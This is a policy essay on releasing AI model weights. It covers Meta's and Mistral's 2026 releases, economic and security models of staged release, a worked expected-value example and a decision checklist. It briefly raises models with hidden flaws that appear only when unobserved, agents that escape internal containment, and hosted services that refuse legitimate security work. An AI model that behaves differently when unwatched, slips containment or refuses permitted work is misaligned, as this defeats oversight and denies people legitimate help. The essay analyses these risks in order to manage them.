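Meta published the weights of its Llama models until 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without releasing the weights. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that Glimmer has a permissive licence and runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta said it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model.

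Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave two main reasons for the return to open weights. He argued that a few companies shouldn't control the most powerful AI, and that American open models need to compete with Chinese ones. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* adds that he considers falling behind in AI a potentially larger long-term threat to national security than individual risks from developing it.

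Zuckerberg's argument about power was as good in April as in August, so it can't by itself explain why Meta closed its models and then opened them again. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the closing to the poor reception of Llama 4. By August, Chinese open models rivalled the best American systems, so Meta may have had less income to lose by giving its own away. Meta also has many products that would benefit if outsiders improved its models. These explanations are inferences, but they fit the timing better than the argument about power does.

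None of the stated or inferred reasons is a finding that a particular model was safe to publish. However, Meta plans to let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, which would be a real check if the criteria could stop a release that made commercial sense.

Mistral, a French developer, offered a preview of its Large 4 model through an API on 6 October 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 October. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that Mistral planned to monitor the public API and block malicious requests automatically. Mistral also planned a private API where leading security companies and state authorities could test the model's cyber abilities in more depth.

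Mistral's stated reasons were about access. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder, said that customers sometimes couldn't use closed models to defend themselves. Pierre Stock, another executive, said that once copies had spread across the internet, it would be much harder for anyone to cut customers off. Critics of open weights call this irreversibility the main danger.

Mistral also has commercial reasons to take this position. According to the Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, the company promotes self-hosting and a European service under European law, which should appeal to governments and companies that don't want to depend on American suppliers. Even the compressed versions of Large 4 need four to eight high-end chips, so many customers will probably still pay Mistral to host it.

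The three-week preview looks weak as a safety measure. Mistral announced the release date for the weights before the preview had produced any evidence. It was also still training the model and expected the published version to score higher than the preview. Some of what testers learned in October might therefore not have applied to the weights Mistral planned to publish.

### What formal models add

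Several researchers have modelled the choice mathematically. Some predict what a company will do to maximise its profit, and others study what would be best for society.

In Habibi's model, a company publishes its weights if its lead over the best open model is small and keeps them closed if the lead is large. Medium-sized companies are the most willing to publish, because a company with few products of its own needs the income from an API and a company that dominates the market gains little from outside help. Habibi also concludes that a company with a large lead has a financial reason to lobby for rules that slow down open models, whether or not those rules make anyone safer.

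Qiu and colleagues likewise find that a company tends to close its model as the model improves, because it can earn enough from a better model without other companies adapting it. Xu and colleagues add that customers who build on a model learn its quirks, which makes switching harder. If this effect is strong, a developer may charge little at first to keep customers later. A law requiring full openness can then backfire by making switching so easy that the developer stops trying to keep its customers and raises its price, and customers invest less in using AI. This happens only under certain conditions, and may not happen if customers can apply what they learned to another model.

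These three models leave out harm to people outside the market, so they are more useful for predicting what developers will do than for deciding what developers should do.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does include harm, in the form of attacks on software. In its model, defenders have more steps than attackers, because they also have to test patches and wait for people to install them. Giving both sides the same AI model on the same day leaves the attackers' advantage in place. Giving it to defenders first helps them, and this was the developer's best choice across the range of assumptions tested. But the estimates of what each side can do came from a panel of language models, and the paper assumed that attackers would have only the previous generation of models until the public release.

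Commey drops that assumption. Attackers might steal the model, copy it through its answers or use a rival's. The chance that defenders get protection in place before attackers have an equivalent model, and before the public release, is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is how fast defenders deploy protection, λ is how fast attackers get an equivalent, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, which means that defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. With a head start of one year, defenders succeed 70% of the time. With three weeks, as in Mistral's case, they succeed 13% of the time.

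Commey also compares four policies: hosted access, a head start for defenders followed by public weights, immediate public weights with safeguards, and immediate public weights with minimal restrictions. Each was best in some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions in the main test. Public weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them and hosted access in 18%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't odds. Hosted access was best in 32% of combinations with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones.

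The most useful idea in Commey's paper is to ask who would be delayed if a developer withheld its weights. Government hackers may soon get an equivalent model anyway, while a small hospital's security staff may not. But withholding also delays malicious amateurs, who have few other ways to get such a model. A developer that justifies withholding weights by the delay it causes should say which of these groups it expects to delay, and for how long.

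### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a finished model that may have a hidden flaw, and it has already run the tests it could. The gains and losses are in arbitrary units and include effects on everyone, even people who never use the model.

| | Open weights | API | Internal use | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the model is safe | 100 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
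| Loss if it has the flaw | 3,000 | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected value at a 5% chance of a flaw | −55 | 55.5 | 23.5 | 0 |

The gains and losses reflect how many people can use the model, and the losses also depend on whether the developer can withdraw it. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, the expected value of each channel is

(1 − *p*) × gain − *p* × loss.

For open weights at 5%, this is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55. The API is clearly the best choice.

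Comparing the channels in pairs shows where the best choice changes. Open weights gain 10 more than the API if the model is safe and lose 2,400 more if it isn't. The two are equally good when 10(1 − *p*) = 2,400*p*, or *p* ≈ 0.41%. The same calculation for the other pairs gives this table.

| Chance of a hidden flaw | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.41% | Open weights |
| 0.41% to 10.7% | API |
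| 10.7% to 23.1% | Internal use |
| Above 23.1% | No deployment |

The developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the chance of a flaw to choose the API, because the API is the best choice whether that chance is 1% or 10%. To justify releasing open weights here, the developer would have to be confident that the chance is below about 1 in 240, and no available test can provide that confidence about how a model behaves when unobserved.

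This result depends on the invented gains. Someone who thinks that open weights prevent a dangerous concentration of power might value them at 200 if the model is safe. Open weights would then beat the API at any chance of a flaw up to 4.4%. People who agree about a model's safety may therefore still disagree about releasing it because they value openness differently, in which case they should argue about that value directly.

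The losses also shrink if the flaw is a dangerous ability that a rival's open model will soon offer anyway, because the developer should then count only the risk its own release adds. But some losses may be too serious to trade against ordinary gains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) asks developers to weigh costs and benefits before publishing weights, but calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model that can create weapons of mass destruction. A developer that accepts such a limit should apply it before calculating gains and losses.

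### When internal use stops being the cautious choice

The loss of 100 for internal use assumes that the developer can contain the model. OpenAI's experience with its own agents in July suggests that this assumption may be optimistic. If the internal loss is 400, internal use is never the best choice. The API is then best from 0.41% to 13%, and above 13% the developer shouldn't deploy the model at all.

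Theft has nearly the same effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them, in which case a flaw causes a loss of 3,000. The expected loss from a flawed internal model rises from 100 to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 390, while the API's rises from 600 to 840. Internal use is again no longer the best choice, because most of its advantage came from limiting access to a few people. A developer should make sure it can protect its weights before treating internal use as the safe option.

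### What waiting is worth

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends publishing weights after a period on an API only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. The example shows how hard it can be to gain that confidence from an API trial.

Suppose a year on the API would reveal 80% of flaws, and the year passes without any sign of one. The chance of a flaw falls from 5% to

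(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1.04%.

That is a big improvement but still two and a half times the 0.41% at which open weights become the best choice. The trial would have to reveal about 92% of flaws for a clean result to justify publishing the weights.

We can also calculate what the option to publish is worth. If a trial reveals a share *d* of flaws, then publishing after a clean result is better than staying on the API by an average of

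0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × 2,400.

The first part is the extra gain if the model is safe, and the second is the extra loss from flaws that the trial missed. The option is worth 9.5 with a perfect trial and 3.5 with a trial that reveals 95% of flaws. If the trial reveals only 80% of flaws, publishing after a clean result would lose 14.5 on average, so the developer should stay on the API.

Waiting has little downside here because customers can use the API in the meantime. The downside would be larger if the model's main benefits required the weights. Either way, a year of evidence that customers are satisfied would not, by itself, bring the developer any closer to justifying publication.

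It also can't simply repeat the trial until the chance of a flaw is low enough. If each year-long trial had an independent 80% chance of revealing any flaw, two clean years would lower the chance of a flaw to 0.21%, low enough to publish the weights. But "reveals 80% of flaws" could also mean that 80% of possible flaws always show up within a year and the other 20% never do, perhaps because they appear only in situations that never arise on the API. The first clean year would then lower the chance to 1.04%, and ten more would not lower it further.

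Even if only a tenth of possible flaws were hidden in this way, no number of clean trials could bring the chance below 0.52%. To lower it further, the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

### When the developer doesn't pay for the damage

So far the example has counted everyone's losses. But a developer might expect to pay only a tenth of them, because the damage exceeds what it owns or victims can't trace the harm to it. For that developer, the extra loss from publishing a flawed model would be 240 rather than society's 2,400, so it would prefer open weights whenever the chance of a flaw is below 10 / 250 = 4%.

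At 3%, for example, publishing the weights makes this developer 2.5 better off than using the API, but makes society as a whole 62.3 worse off. If the developer started at 5%, first running a trial that revealed only 21% of flaws would be enough to make publishing look worthwhile. The developer might sincerely describe this as a careful staged release.

The bias can also go the other way. If users get most of the benefit of open weights, the developer may earn 60 from the API and only 20 from publishing, so it would keep even a perfectly safe model closed. Commey makes the same point about companies that profit from controlling access but don't count the harm to defenders without access. A developer's preferred channel is therefore weak evidence about which one is safest.

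### A checklist for the decision

The order matters because some answers rule out a channel and make the later steps unnecessary.

1. **Name the people affected.** List who would gain and who could be harmed in each channel, including people who aren't customers. For each group, estimate how soon they could get an equivalent model elsewhere.
2. **Apply the absolute limits.** Run the worst-case tests. If the result crosses a line the company has set in advance, rule out open weights, however large the benefits.
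3. **Decide about internal use separately.** If staff can't contain the model, stop using it. Don't treat internal use as what happens by default when a public release fails its review.
4. **Estimate the chance of a hidden flaw as a range.** Ask several people to do this independently, including someone who doesn't work on the model. Then calculate where the best choice changes, and see whether the range crosses any of those points.
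5. **Choose the narrowest channel that provides the benefits.** If researchers need the weights but the public doesn't, consider a controlled download. If only security teams need the full model, give them vetted access.
6. **Redo the calculation with the company's own share of the losses.** If the answer changes, give the decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.
7. **Before waiting, write down what the delay should reveal.** Say how likely it is to expose a flaw, and what result would stop the release. If nothing could, the company is only choosing a launch date.
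8. **Release the version that the company tested.** If training continues during the trial, repeat the important tests on the final weights.
9. **Set the conditions for reopening the decision.** Commey suggests four: another developer publishes a comparable model, the cost of running the model falls sharply, people are removing its safeguards, or promised protections haven't arrived. For open weights, reopening the decision can affect only the next release and the defences around this one.

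Some signs that a decision has gone wrong appear before any disaster:

- The estimated risk falls as the launch date gets closer, although nobody has produced new evidence.
- Testers find a serious problem and the release date doesn't move.
- Defenders have had early access for months, but few of their fixes have reached users.
- Legitimate security teams leave the hosted service because it refuses their work, while investigators keep finding attackers on it.
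- Versions with the safeguards removed become more popular than the original weights.
- The company delays the public release for safety reasons but gives the model more permissions on its own network.
- Nobody can name a result that would have led to a different choice.
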